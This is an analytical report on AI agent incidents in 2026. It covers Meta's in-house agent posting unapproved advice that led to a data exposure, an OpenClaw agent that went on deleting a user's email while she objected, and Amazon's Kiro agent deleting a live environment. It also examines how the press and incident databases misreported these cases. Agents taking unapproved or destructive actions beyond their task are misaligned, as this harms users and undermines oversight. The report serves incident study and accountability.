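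The Register criticized version 2.0 for still leaving the sandbox off by default. This weakens the computer's security, because code running outside a sandbox may reach the user's files and other programs. It is less relevant to Yue's case, because her mail was on Google's servers, and an agent with permission to change a Gmail account can trash its messages even from inside a sandbox.

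## The March data exposure

The March exposure came two to three weeks after the February deletion. Jyoti Mann of The Information broke the story after seeing internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed the incident.

The evidence for the March exposure is better than for the February deletion, but far fewer details are public. The messages and the report remain private. Most other outlets retold Mann's article, and some added statements from Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton.

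### From a forum question to exposed data

The incident began when an employee asked a technical question on an internal discussion forum, which is routine at Meta. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyze the question, and the agent posted its advice on the forum as a reply without the engineer's approval.

According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer was supposed to see the reply. The Verge called the post public, meaning only that other employees could read it on the forum.

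Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* says the engineer had not directed the agent to post, but no report says the engineer had told it not to. The Verge found it unclear whether the engineer had planned to share the answer anyway. Clayton said the agent ran "within a secure development environment", but that environment did not keep the agent from posting.

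An employee followed the incorrect advice, and for about two hours some engineers could see company and user data that they should not have had access to. How the advice led to the exposure is the least documented part of the story. Engadget described a "domino effect", and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* described a chain reaction. Both phrases suggest several steps, but neither outlet listed them.

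Clayton told The Verge that the agent did nothing except reply, so the employee's action exposed the data. The employee may have changed the access control rules, which decide which employees can see which data, perhaps without realizing what the change would do. For example, if an engineer replaces a rule that gives one team access with a rule that gives all engineers access, the data is open to all of them at once, without anyone copying or sending it. No report describes such a change.

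### The date

March 18, the date most often given for the incident, is when the news broke. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off Script* gives it as the day Meta confirmed the incident to The Information, and OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) files the case under that date. The Information wrote that the incident had occurred "last week". March 18 was a Wednesday, so the exposure happened in the week of Monday, March 9, but the exact day is not public.

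### Who followed the advice

The employee who followed the advice was most likely the one who had asked the question. TechCrunch's article, which Ammon News reprinted, Engadget, and Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) all say so directly.

Other reports were vaguer. The Verge wrote "an employee", The Decoder "a second employee", and Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, "another employee". Each phrase could mean the person who asked the question or someone else who read the thread.

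The three clear accounts all draw on The Information, so they count for little more than one source. But none of the vaguer accounts contradicts them, and the person with the technical problem had the best reason to try the solution.

Clayton's statement to The Verge also fits. Clayton said that the employee "interacting with the system" knew the reply came from a bot, citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply on the thread. That employee is probably the person who asked, but could be the engineer who had used the agent. This matters to the dispute over blame because Meta's defense depends partly on what the person who followed the advice knew.

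### How long the exposure lasted

The best estimate of the exposure's length is just under two hours. The Verge, Privacy Guides and Landymore report "almost two hours", The Decoder reports "nearly" two, and TechCrunch and Engadget report two. Only ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports "over two hours", but it credits The Information, the same source the others used, so this is probably a mistake.

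A few minutes' difference in the length of the exposure matters less than how long it took anyone to notice. Meta's incident reports normally record this, according to hamy.xyz's *How Meta runs blameless Post-mortems at scale* (2024), by a former Instagram engineer who handled more than 50 incidents there. The reports give separate times for when a problem started, was detected, reached the right team, was first contained, and was fixed for everyone affected. Detection within ten minutes would mean that Meta's monitoring worked and the repair was slow, while detection after an hour and a half would mean that the monitoring was the weaker part.

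### What Sev 1 means

Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its internal scale. "Sev" stands for "site event", according to a correction in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which originally said it stood for "severe engineering vulnerability". *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), by Meta engineers Abreu, Murali and colleagues, instead defines a Sev as a severe fault that affects end users.

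Meta uses the Sev scale for outages, software bugs and outside events as well as security incidents. In 2022, for example, Russia's block on Facebook and Instagram was a level-one Sev. Several reports on the March exposure described the scale more narrowly, as one for security incidents.

A Sev is not unusual in itself, so an incident's level is more informative than the fact that it was called a Sev. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), which examined Facebook's data centers, notes that the company encouraged employees to open a Sev for every incident that affected its live systems. @Scale's *Meta's SEV Culture*, the description of a talk by Meta engineers, suggests that more Sevs make the company more reliable because engineers learn from them.

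The published descriptions of the levels have changed over the years:

| Date of description | Levels | Place of Sev 1 | Examples of Sev 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 to 3 | Highest | Outage of an entire product or data center |
| 2022 | 0 and 1 mentioned | Below level 0 | A ranking fault in Facebook's News Feed |
| June 2026 | 0 to 5 | Second-highest of six | None given |

The June 2026 description comes from *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026). Meta had apparently added a level above Sev 1 by 2022, unless the 2019 study, which dealt with network failures, left it out. The Verge reported that Meta reserved level 0 for the most dramatic emergencies, such as a global outage. Anyone who relied on the 2019 study would therefore mistake the March exposure for an incident of the highest severity.

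Sev 1 was still a serious rating. The News Feed fault exposed up to half of all News Feed views to possible "integrity risks" over six months, according to an internal report. The level was also rare among the incidents that Facebook traced to its core network devices in 2017. About 4 percent were level 1, 15 percent level 2 and 81 percent level 3, according to the 2019 study. These figures are old and cover one kind of equipment, so they don't measure how often Meta used Sev 1 in 2026.

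A leak in June 2026 is a closer comparison. It made employees' private conversations and performance data accessible across the company, and Quartz (2026) cited one employee who said the material included tax and medical records. Meta rated that leak only Sev 2. The March exposure may have received the higher rating because it involved user data, but Meta has not published its criteria.

According to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures*, Facebook's engineers never lowered a Sev's level as they brought the problem under control, so the rating reflected the incident at its worst. If that rule still applied in March 2026, the exposure would have remained a Sev 1 even if Meta later found that nobody had looked at the data.

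### The other security issues

Issues besides the agent's advice apparently contributed to the exposure. Engadget reported that Meta's internal report mentioned unspecified additional issues that led to the breach. Privacy Guides wrote that "the employee" had told The Information about other security issues that made the incident more severe.

Engadget and Privacy Guides were both summarizing The Information, and Engadget is more likely to be right about where the claim came from. The Information had seen the incident report. The only employees in Privacy Guides' account are the two involved in the incident, and no other outlet mentions an interview with either of them.

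The role of the other issues is less clear. If they helped cause the breach, the wrong advice might have been harmless without them. For example, a system's permissions might already have been too broad, and the employee's change might have made that system reachable. If they only added to the severity, the advice could have exposed the data by itself, but the incident might have received a lower rating without them. In either case, the Sev 1 rating reflects more than the agent's mistake.

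### Meta's statement on user data

Meta told The Information and The Verge that "no user data was mishandled", and ITPro quotes the same words from a statement to The Guardian.

Meta's statement does not cover company data, and it does not rule out that an unauthorized engineer opened a user's records. Meta presumably meant that nobody had misused user data, since showing it to the wrong employees could reasonably count as mishandling.

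Engadget also cited a source who saw no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access or made the data public. The Decoder attributed much the same assurance to Meta's spokesperson. The strength of this evidence depends on how Meta checked, which it has not described. If the systems logged every file opened, a search of the logs could show that no unauthorized person had looked, which would be much stronger evidence than a lack of misuse reports.

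Serious harm nonetheless seems unlikely. The access lasted about two hours, and the people who gained it were Meta's own engineers, most of whom probably did not know they had it. Engadget said the outcome might owe more to "dumb luck" than anything else, which is fair, because there is no reported sign that a safeguard kept the engineers from using their access.

### What is still not public

Some basic facts about the incident remain undisclosed:

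- the text of the question and of the agent's reply
- the name of the agent and the language model it used
- the setting, command or code that the employee changed
- the kinds of data that became accessible
- the number of users whose data was involved, and of engineers who could see it
- how Meta discovered the exposure and closed it

Reports disagree even on what general kind of data was exposed. The Information described it as sensitive company and user data, while Privacy Guides described it as data about employees and users. TechCrunch wrote of "massive amounts" of data and Landymore of "troves", but neither gave a figure.

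ComplexDiscovery listed the exposed data as proprietary code, business strategies and user-related datasets. It credited The Information's reporting, as summarized by TechCrunch and others, but TechCrunch's account mentions only company and user-related data. ComplexDiscovery may have elaborated on that phrase, so its list is not good evidence of what the engineers could see.

Meta very probably has most of the missing facts in writing. According to hamy.xyz, a Sev report includes the root cause, the impact and a timeline, and the most serious incidents go to a review meeting, where experts and the affected teams agree on how to prevent a repeat. Meta holds a company-wide meeting for the worst cases and separate ones for areas such as privacy. A Sev 1 involving user data would be an obvious candidate for review, but Meta has not said whether it held a review or what changed as a result.

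There appears to be no later account that fills these gaps, and no public sign that a regulator opened an inquiry or that Meta changed its rules for agents because of the incident. The AI Incident Database, which has a copy of The Verge's article, still listed only two reports on the case in late November 2026.

A regulator could have been involved without the public knowing. EU law requires companies to notify a regulator of unauthorized access to personal data unless the access is unlikely to put people at risk, and regulators do not routinely publish these notices. It is not known whether the March exposure included data about people in the EU, or whether Meta notified anyone.

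## Who or what caused the March exposure

Meta and the press agree on most of the events but not on what to blame. The Information reported that a "rogue AI agent" acted without approval, which led to the exposure. Meta said that the agent only answered a question, that the answer was labeled as automated, and that a human could have given the same advice. In a statement quoted by ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, the company also said the incident would not have happened "had the engineer… known better, or did other checks".

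Four things led to the exposure. The agent posted without approval, its advice was wrong, an employee followed the advice, and Meta's systems let that action expose data to people who should not have seen it. One way to weigh these factors is to ask, for each, whether the exposure would have happened without it. More than one may have been necessary, so this test is not enough to divide the blame.

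### The unapproved post

If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer using it, the other employee would not have found the answer on the forum, and the exposure probably would not have happened that day.

An approval step might not have prevented the exposure. The engineer would have had to spot the mistake or decide not to share the answer. The engineer had asked an agent to analyze the question, so the right answer may not have been obvious, and people often approve a plausible reply after a quick look. The other employee could also have asked an agent the same question directly.

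Meta's statement that the agent did nothing except reply is consistent with The Information's report, because the reply was the unapproved action. The Information's opening sentence is easy to misread as meaning that the agent itself opened access to the data. ACS wrote that the agent "inadvertently provided access" to it, which goes further than the evidence. ACS also wrote that the agent detected the question on the forum by itself, although an engineer had given it the question to analyze. The agent went one step beyond that task by replying, but no report describes it defying an order, so "rogue" is a strong word for what it did.

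The missing approval also weakens Meta's point about the label. On a staff forum, readers can normally assume that whoever posts an answer has at least read it. A footer identifying a reply as automated doesn't show whether a colleague checked it first. Meta has not published the footer's wording, and no report makes clear whether the reply appeared under the engineer's name. If it did, the employee could have known that a bot wrote the advice and still believed that an engineer had approved it.

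### The wrong advice

Correct advice would almost certainly have prevented the exposure, so the agent's error was one of the causes. Meta is right that a human could have given the same wrong advice, but the human's mistake would then have been one of the causes too.

Comparing the agent with a human is more useful for judging whether the agent made such a mistake more likely. That would require knowing how often Meta's agents and engineers each answer similar questions wrongly, and Meta has published neither rate.

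Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, argued that agents lack the context employees accumulate. An engineer who has spent years at a company may know which systems hold customer data and which changes have caused trouble before. An agent has only what its model learned in training and what is in its context window, so it could suggest a step that solves the technical problem but gives the wrong people access to data.

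O'Reilly knows this kind of software well. He led security work for OpenClaw during its rapid rise, according to the profile on his website, *Jamieson O'Reilly*. He is also chief executive of Aether AI, which builds agents that imitate attackers, so he has a commercial interest in how companies see the risks of AI.

Andrew Philp of TrendAI, an AI consultancy, made an argument similar to ACS's, comparing agents' small context windows to a child's short attention span. But a forum question and its answer are short, so the window was probably large enough. More likely, it lacked some fact about Meta's systems, perhaps one that nobody had written down.

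O'Reilly's argument is plausible, but testing it on this case would require the text of the reply. The agent may have made an ordinary technical error that had nothing to do with knowledge of Meta.

### The decision to follow the advice

Meta's best argument is that the agent did not change any system, so the data would not have been exposed if the employee had ignored its advice or found the mistake in it. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, agreed about how the breach worked, telling ITPro that the agent had needed no privileged access, only "a human to trust its output". But he drew a different lesson, that most organizations were not planning for this kind of threat.

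The person who followed the advice was probably the one who had asked the question. If so, Meta's remark that the engineer should have "known better" is unfair, because people ask technical questions when they do not know the answer.

The criticism about "other checks" is more reasonable. An engineer working near sensitive data should find out what a change will do before making it, but Meta has not said which checks were available. A trial run might have shown that the technical problem was gone without showing who could now see the data. To catch that, the employee would have needed something like a list of everyone who would gain access, or a review by the team responsible for the data. Meta has a good case if it provided such a check and the employee skipped it, but without one the employee had much less chance of noticing the mistake.

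### Whether labels make people check

Meta's point about the label depends on people being more careful with advice when they know it comes from a machine. Recent research gives little reason to rely on this.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a plain label in an experiment with 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no label, another saw a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human," and two more saw warnings that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

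The plain banner had no detectable effect. Participants who saw it trusted the chatbot about as much as those who saw no label and were about as sure that they were in the right (a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a reduction of 0.15 to an increase of 0.06). The stronger warnings lowered trust slightly but did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence on how people judged the conflict.

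Warnings about mistakes have not worked much better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, most of them on people using AI to complete a task. The review treated doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it as separate responses, since a person can doubt an answer and still act on it. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

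Other measures looked more promising. Citing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong answers, probably because it made checking easier. Telling people where a system tended to fail helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. But explanations sometimes made people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones, and an agent's reply on a technical forum is likely to include an explanation.

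A label can even increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers in finance, medicine and AI-generated information, some participants took an AI disclaimer as a sign that the system was honest.

Engineers might be more careful than the general public. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) surveyed software engineers and found that most respondents rejected deploying model-written code without review, though they increasingly turned to language models for information. The answers were self-reported, and someone who reviews every line of code may be less strict with a few steps suggested on a forum.

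For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Zhou, Saghi and colleagues watched seven student and seven professional engineers work on their own projects for an hour each. They recorded 2,013 actions, 808 of which involved a language model, and judged that 48.8 percent of all the actions showed a cognitive bias, meaning a systematic error in judgment. The figure was 56.4 percent for actions involving a model, which implies about 44 percent for the rest.

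The paper's abstract instead gives 56.4 percent as the share of biased actions that involved a model. The two versions cannot both be right, and the introduction's version better fits the paper's comparison between the two kinds of action. A biased action is not necessarily a wrong one, and Zhou and colleagues did not give developers bad advice and count how many followed it.

This research cannot establish why the Meta employee trusted the reply or whether that person checked it. The studies measured averages in other settings, and 14 developers are too few to represent engineers in general. The employee may have been unusually careless, or may have made a reasonable check that missed the problem. Still, the research suggests that a footer was not much of a safeguard. Meta has evidence that the employee knew the reply came from a bot, but people often rely on a bot's advice even when they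 know its source.

### The access controls

The employee's action exposed the data only because Meta's systems allowed it. If the software had blocked the action, or held it until a second person approved it, the same bad advice might have done no harm. The second person could also have missed the problem, but would have been reviewing the change itself rather than a persuasive explanation of it. A tighter limit on how much data one employee could open would have reduced the exposure even if everyone had believed the agent.

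*Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) describes the advice as steps that made a large volume of sensitive information visible to staff. This suggests that one employee could carry out the whole procedure, though a review may have taken place and missed the problem. Engadget mentioned that Meta's internal report included additional issues, and these may have included faults in the access controls.

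Meta defended the agent by saying that a human could have given the same advice. If so, an employee could have caused the same exposure without any agent, and Meta should already have been protecting its data against that. By that reasoning, the systems around the agent are at least as much to blame as the employee.

In Meta's favor, no large company can block every harmful change by an authorized engineer. Engineers need broad powers to repair systems quickly, and requiring a second approval for every change would delay many harmless ones. Whether Meta should have required a second approval here depends on how sensitive the system was and how easily the employee could have foreseen the result.

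Tarek Nseir, a co-founder of the AI consultancy Valliance (*Valliance co-founder Tarek Nseir*, 2025), argued that Meta had skipped a proper risk assessment. He benefits if businesses conclude that they need more help with AI. There is no public evidence of what assessment Meta did, and an accident does not prove that it did none.

He may still be right about what such an assessment needed to cover. Meta said the agent ran in a secure development environment, so it had apparently considered what the agent could do to its systems. It is less clear whether Meta had considered what employees might do after reading the agent's answers.

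The two accounts are therefore compatible. The Information is right that the agent posted without approval, and Meta is right that an employee's decision came between the post and the exposure. The exposure probably required both the post and the decision. The access controls were likely just as important, but neither account explains them. Meta was responsible for those controls, whether the bad advice came from an agent or a person.

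### Amazon's similar disputes

Amazon had already had a similar dispute with the press over a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing division. According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times about a 13-hour interruption to one AWS system. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this and another outage were "small but entirely foreseeable."

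Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or manual change. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. It also denied that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

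Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's report are also compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action and badly set permissions can let it go ahead. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and peer review was not mandatory. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which was sensible but also suggests that the problem went beyond one user's mistake.

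The Decoder and ACS both compared this outage with the March exposure. The companies' defenses were similar, since both blamed a human, but the agents' roles were less alike. Kiro reportedly made the damaging change itself, while Meta's agent gave advice that a person carried out.

A later incident at Amazon was more like Meta's. In March 2026, responding to reports about outages on its shopping site, Amazon acknowledged that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

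"Unrelated to AI" is hard to accept when an AI tool supplied the advice. But Amazon did admit that its systems let one mistake spread too far, which Meta has not said publicly about its own case. The Amazon incident is also relevant to O'Reilly's argument, because the tool had some of the company's accumulated knowledge, but that knowledge was out of date. An experienced engineer might have known not to trust the page.

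Amazon may have been less confident internally than in public. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that a document prepared for a staff meeting first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting. According to CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools and said that only one of the incidents had involved AI.

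### Accountability

Before the March exposure, Kate Crawford had criticized what she called "accountability laundering", in which a company avoids responsibility by saying that the algorithm did it. She was responding to the deletion of Yue's emails, in remarks that Ahmed reported on March 5.

Meta's defense in March was almost the opposite, since it pointed to a person. Crawford's criticism therefore does not apply directly, but blaming one employee can also draw attention away from the company's decisions. Meta chose to give engineers an agent that could post on the forum, and it set the rules for access to its data. The phrase "rogue agent" can also distract from those decisions, because it suggests that a machine acted alone. That could be more convenient for Meta than an account of how its systems let the mistake through.

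Courts and tribunals have not excused people and companies for AI errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity and held the company responsible for the chatbot's misleading information. They also describe courts that penalized lawyers for filing AI-generated documents with invented citations, because the lawyers had failed to check them. Those cases did not involve advice between employees, so they do not settle who was at fault at Meta. But they suggest that an employee can have a duty to check AI output while the company is also responsible for its tools.

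According to Ahmed, Crawford proposes full transparency and an audit of the whole process to establish what went wrong and who is responsible. For the March exposure, an audit would have to cover the agent's reply, the employee's change, and the safeguards around that change. Meta's unpublished incident report may already cover all three.

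## How the press joined the two incidents

When The Information broke the story of the March exposure, Yue's post was just over three weeks old and millions of people had seen it. Meta then compared its in-house agent to OpenClaw, the tool that had deleted her email. The February deletion gave reporters a recent precedent, and many of them mentioned it.

### The wording of the link

TechCrunch wrote that rogue AI agents had "already posed a problem at Meta" and gave Yue's inbox as its example. The Verge wrote that OpenClaw "went more directly rogue at Meta" when it deleted an employee's emails without permission. "More directly" is fair, since OpenClaw removed the mail itself while the in-house agent only gave advice. "At Meta" is less accurate in both articles, because the mailbox was very probably private and the computer was Yue's own. A reader of either sentence alone could easily think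 that OpenClaw had been running on Meta's systems.

Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) went further, introducing The Verge's article by saying that "an AI agent went rogue at Meta" for the second time in a month. Slashdot's readers mostly objected to the word "rogue". One argued that if an employee named Bob had posted the same bad advice, people would say the company had too few controls against human error, not that Bob had gone rogue.

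The Decoder wrote that the March exposure "isn't an isolated case", citing Yue's emails and the December outage at Amazon Web Services. Including Amazon made this a claim about AI agents in general, which is easier to defend than a claim about Meta. Privacy Guides had only Yue's case to support its statement that "this isn't the first time AI agents have caused issues at Meta". Landymore was more cautious and wrote that Yue's mishap was "perhaps presaging" the March exposure.

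Engadget did not mention Yue. It described the March exposure as the latest case in which employees had "lost control over an AI agent", and compared it with the Amazon outage and a security flaw at Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The Moltbook comparison is weak. Engadget itself attributed that flaw to an oversight in software an AI had written, so no agent had escaped anyone's control.

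VentureBeat linked the incidents most strongly, writing that both "share the same structural problem". It argued that each agent had valid credentials and that after authentication, the step in which a system checks who is making a request, nothing checked whether the user wanted what the agent did next. VentureBeat connected this to the "confused deputy", a security term for a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. ComplexDiscovery took up the argument under the heading "A Pattern, Not an Anomaly" and called the two incidents a turning point for security professionals.

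VentureBeat said that it could not verify Yue's account and that nobody had publicly explained the March exposure in forensic detail, but its wording grew firmer as the article went on. It first wrote that the available evidence "suggests" the failure came after authentication. It later wrote that the agent "held valid credentials the entire time", and by the end that the incident had "proved" the danger was real. The agent could post on Meta's forum, so it presumably did have valid credentials there. But those credentials may have had little to do with the exposure, because an employee took the step that opened the data.

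The article then listed products from four security companies as partial remedies, which made sense only if the exposure was a failure of identity controls. It also cited a survey by Saviynt, in which 47 percent of 235 chief information security officers said they had seen AI agents behave in unintended or unauthorized ways. Saviynt sells identity-security software, so it has an interest in that result, but the survey is still better evidence of a general trend than the two incidents are.

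The reporters were right that the main similarity was an agent taking a step its user had not approved, and that both cases involved people at Meta and happened within a month of each other. Short news stories normally mention a recent, well-known case, and most of these articles made clear that Yue's agent was OpenClaw and the other was an internal tool.

### The Moltbook purchase

TechCrunch added that Meta still seemed enthusiastic about AI agents, since it had just bought Moltbook. Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where OpenClaw agents could post and people were only supposed to watch. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Moltbook co-founder Matt Schlicht said he had written none of the code himself and had left that to his AI assistant.

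Within days, 404 Media reported that Moltbook's database was effectively unsecured, which let people post under the names of agents. Someone had used the flaw to write the site's most alarming post, in which an agent appeared to urge other agents to develop a secret language. The site briefly went offline for a fix, and Schlicht reset every agent's access keys.

Meta confirmed on March 10 that it was buying the site but did not disclose the price. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were due to start on March 16 at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division where Yue works. A Meta spokesperson said the team would open up "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses" and spoke of "secure agentic experiences".

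The purchase only partly supports TechCrunch's remark. It shows that Meta was still interested in agents after two weeks of jokes about Yue's inbox. But Meta confirmed the purchase in the same week as the March exposure and had presumably been negotiating for some time, so the purchase is not evidence that Meta stayed enthusiastic despite the exposure.

### Claims that changed in the retelling

The claim that OpenClaw emptied Yue's inbox appeared the same Monday that her post spread, when Fortune (2026) reported that her agents had "deleted her entire inbox". However, the screenshot that Willison transcribed shows a plan to keep some of the mail, and the apology that The Daily Star quoted mentions only hundreds of emails.

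Some later reports were more accurate. The Decoder and Privacy Guides wrote only that the agent had deleted emails. Landymore wrote in March that the agent had "nearly" wiped out the inbox, which is closer to the evidence but still a guess, because it isn't publicly known how many emails the inbox held.

Accounts of the agent's part in the March exposure changed more. The Information reported that the agent posted advice on a technical issue without approval, which led to the exposure. Meta told The Verge that the agent had done nothing else. ComplexDiscovery, in an article labeled as AI-assisted, wrote that the agent had "autonomously exposed" proprietary code, business strategies and user-related datasets. It also wrote that the content of the post "inadvertently opened access" to the data, and that engineers who came across the post could suddenly see it. This version leaves out the employee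 who exposed the data by following the agent's advice.

SentiSense's *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error*, a news summary, lists the same three kinds of data in nearly the same words and adds that the agent "bypassed identity and access management". Neither The Information's opening account nor Meta's statements mention source code, business strategies or a bypassed control. The similar wording suggests that one text drew on the other, or both on a third, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

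SentiSense's summary also contradicts its own first lines, which correctly describe an engineer who trusted the agent's advice. And it conflicts with VentureBeat's claim that the agent passed every identity check. There is no evidence that the agent passed or bypassed the access controls on the exposed data, since it apparently never tried to reach that data.

*AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes an engineer who consulted an agent on a company forum, received wrong instructions and followed them. This account mistakenly merges two employees into one and omits the agent's unapproved post, which was the reason The Information called the agent rogue.

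Another error was to describe OpenClaw as a Meta product. The Information described an in-house tool "similar to OpenClaw", but the OECD's record of the March exposure refers to "Meta's OpenClaw". Meta's recent purchase of Moltbook, the forum that OpenClaw agents used, may have encouraged the confusion. OpenClaw's creator, however, had joined OpenAI, a competitor. The mistake is serious because it makes the two incidents look like failures of one product and makes Meta seem responsible for both.

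The Information reported that the exposure had happened "last week", but some coverage dated it to March 18, the day Meta confirmed it. VentureBeat correctly gave March 18 as the date of the confirmation, then a few paragraphs later called the incident "the March 18 Meta exposure". SentiSense wrote that the agent exposed data for about two hours that day. The error puts the exposure a week after the Moltbook purchase instead of in the same week, which makes the purchase look like a decision Meta made before it had any trouble with its own agents.

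Meta left room for some of these mistakes by not saying what the employee changed or which data became visible. Writers who wanted to explain the exposure had to infer those details. A short statement from the company could have ruled out the story that an agent broke through access controls. But the missing details do not explain why writers got the date and the ownership of OpenClaw wrong, since the earliest reports had both right.

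### The AI Incident Database

These errors last longer when they enter public databases, which researchers and policymakers use to study how often AI systems cause harm. The AI Incident Database has human editors and cautiously worded entries. Its *Incident 1471* (2026) accurately describes the March exposure, with an agent "purportedly similar to OpenClaw" and an employee who reportedly followed its advice. However, it dates the incident March 18, although the Verge article in the same entry begins by saying the exposure happened "last week".

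The AI Incident Database's entry for the February deletion, *Incident 1542* (2026), lists Steinberger among the system's developers and Yue among its deployers. It mentions Meta only as Yue's employer. An editor created the entry on June 18, almost four months after Yue's post, so it has a higher number than the entry for the later incident.

Both details affect how many incidents a search of the database returns. A search in May would have found the March exposure but not the February deletion. Searching titles for "Meta" now will find both, but searching for systems that Meta deployed should return only the March exposure. The search by deployer fits the evidence better, since no report says Meta deployed Yue's agent.

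### OECD's incident monitor

OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, collects its records automatically. It labels the summaries as AI-generated and warns readers not to report them as its official views. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, as it stood in September 2025, explains the process:

1. A news service groups articles about the same happening into an event.
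2. OpenAI models decide whether the event is an incident, which caused actual harm, a hazard, which could have, or neither.
3. Another OpenAI model writes the title, summary and categories from three articles, which the software picks by the standing of their outlets.
4. The software compares the summary with existing records, and a model decides whether to group them.

The OECD does not verify the articles, so a summary can repeat a prominent outlet's mistake, and the model can add others. The OECD's record of the February deletion gives the right scale, "hundreds of her emails", but lists workers and businesses as the groups affected. A researcher looking for workplace accidents would therefore find an incident that very probably involved a private mailbox.

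The explanation attached to the March record also mentions agents that attacked company systems and stole data. It refers to "other similar cases", so the model was probably summarizing an article about several incidents. A hurried reader could still mistake the attacks and thefts for part of the Meta incident.

A third record may cover Yue's case again. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) draws on Chinese-language articles from February 28 to March 2. It does not name her, but it describes an OpenClaw agent that deleted emails uncontrollably until someone made an emergency intervention, which closely resembles her case. The same record covers lost hard drive data, malicious skills that stole information, and ClawJacked, a flaw that let malicious websites take over agents on a user's computer. If the emails were Yue's, the monitor has counted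 one event twice and combined it with several unrelated ones.

The extra record probably exists because the software adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, and the earliest article in the third record appeared five days after Yue's post.

### Counting incidents from the records

The two databases therefore hold four records of the two incidents, or five if the third OECD record concerns Yue. Someone counting the records could report five AI incidents connected with Meta or OpenClaw. Removing the duplicates leaves two, only one of which involved an agent that Meta had deployed.

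The records are useful for finding articles, but anyone counting incidents carefully has to check the date, the system and the company using it in the earliest of those articles. Agreement between the databases is little extra evidence, because both depend on the press.

Press attention also affects how many records exist. The OECD acknowledges that reported incidents are probably only a subset of those that occur. Yue's post reached millions of people and led to articles in several languages. If another employee lost as many emails and told only the help desk, the incident would not appear in either database.

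## The two incidents compared

Apart from the link to Meta and an agent's unapproved action, the two incidents have little in common.

| | February deletion | March exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | OpenClaw, an outside open-source agent | An in-house agent that Meta has not named |
| Where it ran | Yue's own Mac mini | Meta's "secure development environment" |
| Task | Suggest which emails to archive or delete | Analyze a colleague's technical question |
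| Unapproved act | Trashed and archived emails | Posted its answer on an internal forum |
| Who took the harmful step | The agent | An employee, probably the one who had asked the question |
| Harm | Hundreds of emails gone from an inbox that was very probably private | Company and user data open to engineers without authorization |
| Duration | At least a few minutes, full length unknown | Just under two hours |
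| What ended it | Yue killed all the processes on the Mac mini | Not public |
| Reversible? | Probably, from Gmail's trash and archive | Meta could close the access, but could not undo what anyone had read |
| Evidence | Yue's posts and screenshots, with no public log | Private internal documents that a reporter saw, and Meta's confirmation |

### What the agents did alike

In both incidents, the user asked for analysis that required no changes, but the agent went on to act. Each agent had a tool that could make changes, and the software did not require the user's approval before the agent used it.

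The February agent clearly acted without its user's approval, because it kept removing mail while Yue was objecting. The evidence for March is a report in The Information that the agent replied without the engineer's approval, which Meta has not publicly disputed. The in-house tool may have had no approval check for forum posts, or the engineer may have turned it off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 percent of users of its coding agent had at some time bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

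Yue's agent disobeyed an explicit order. It is unclear whether the engineer gave any instruction about posting, so the in-house agent may not have disobeyed anyone.

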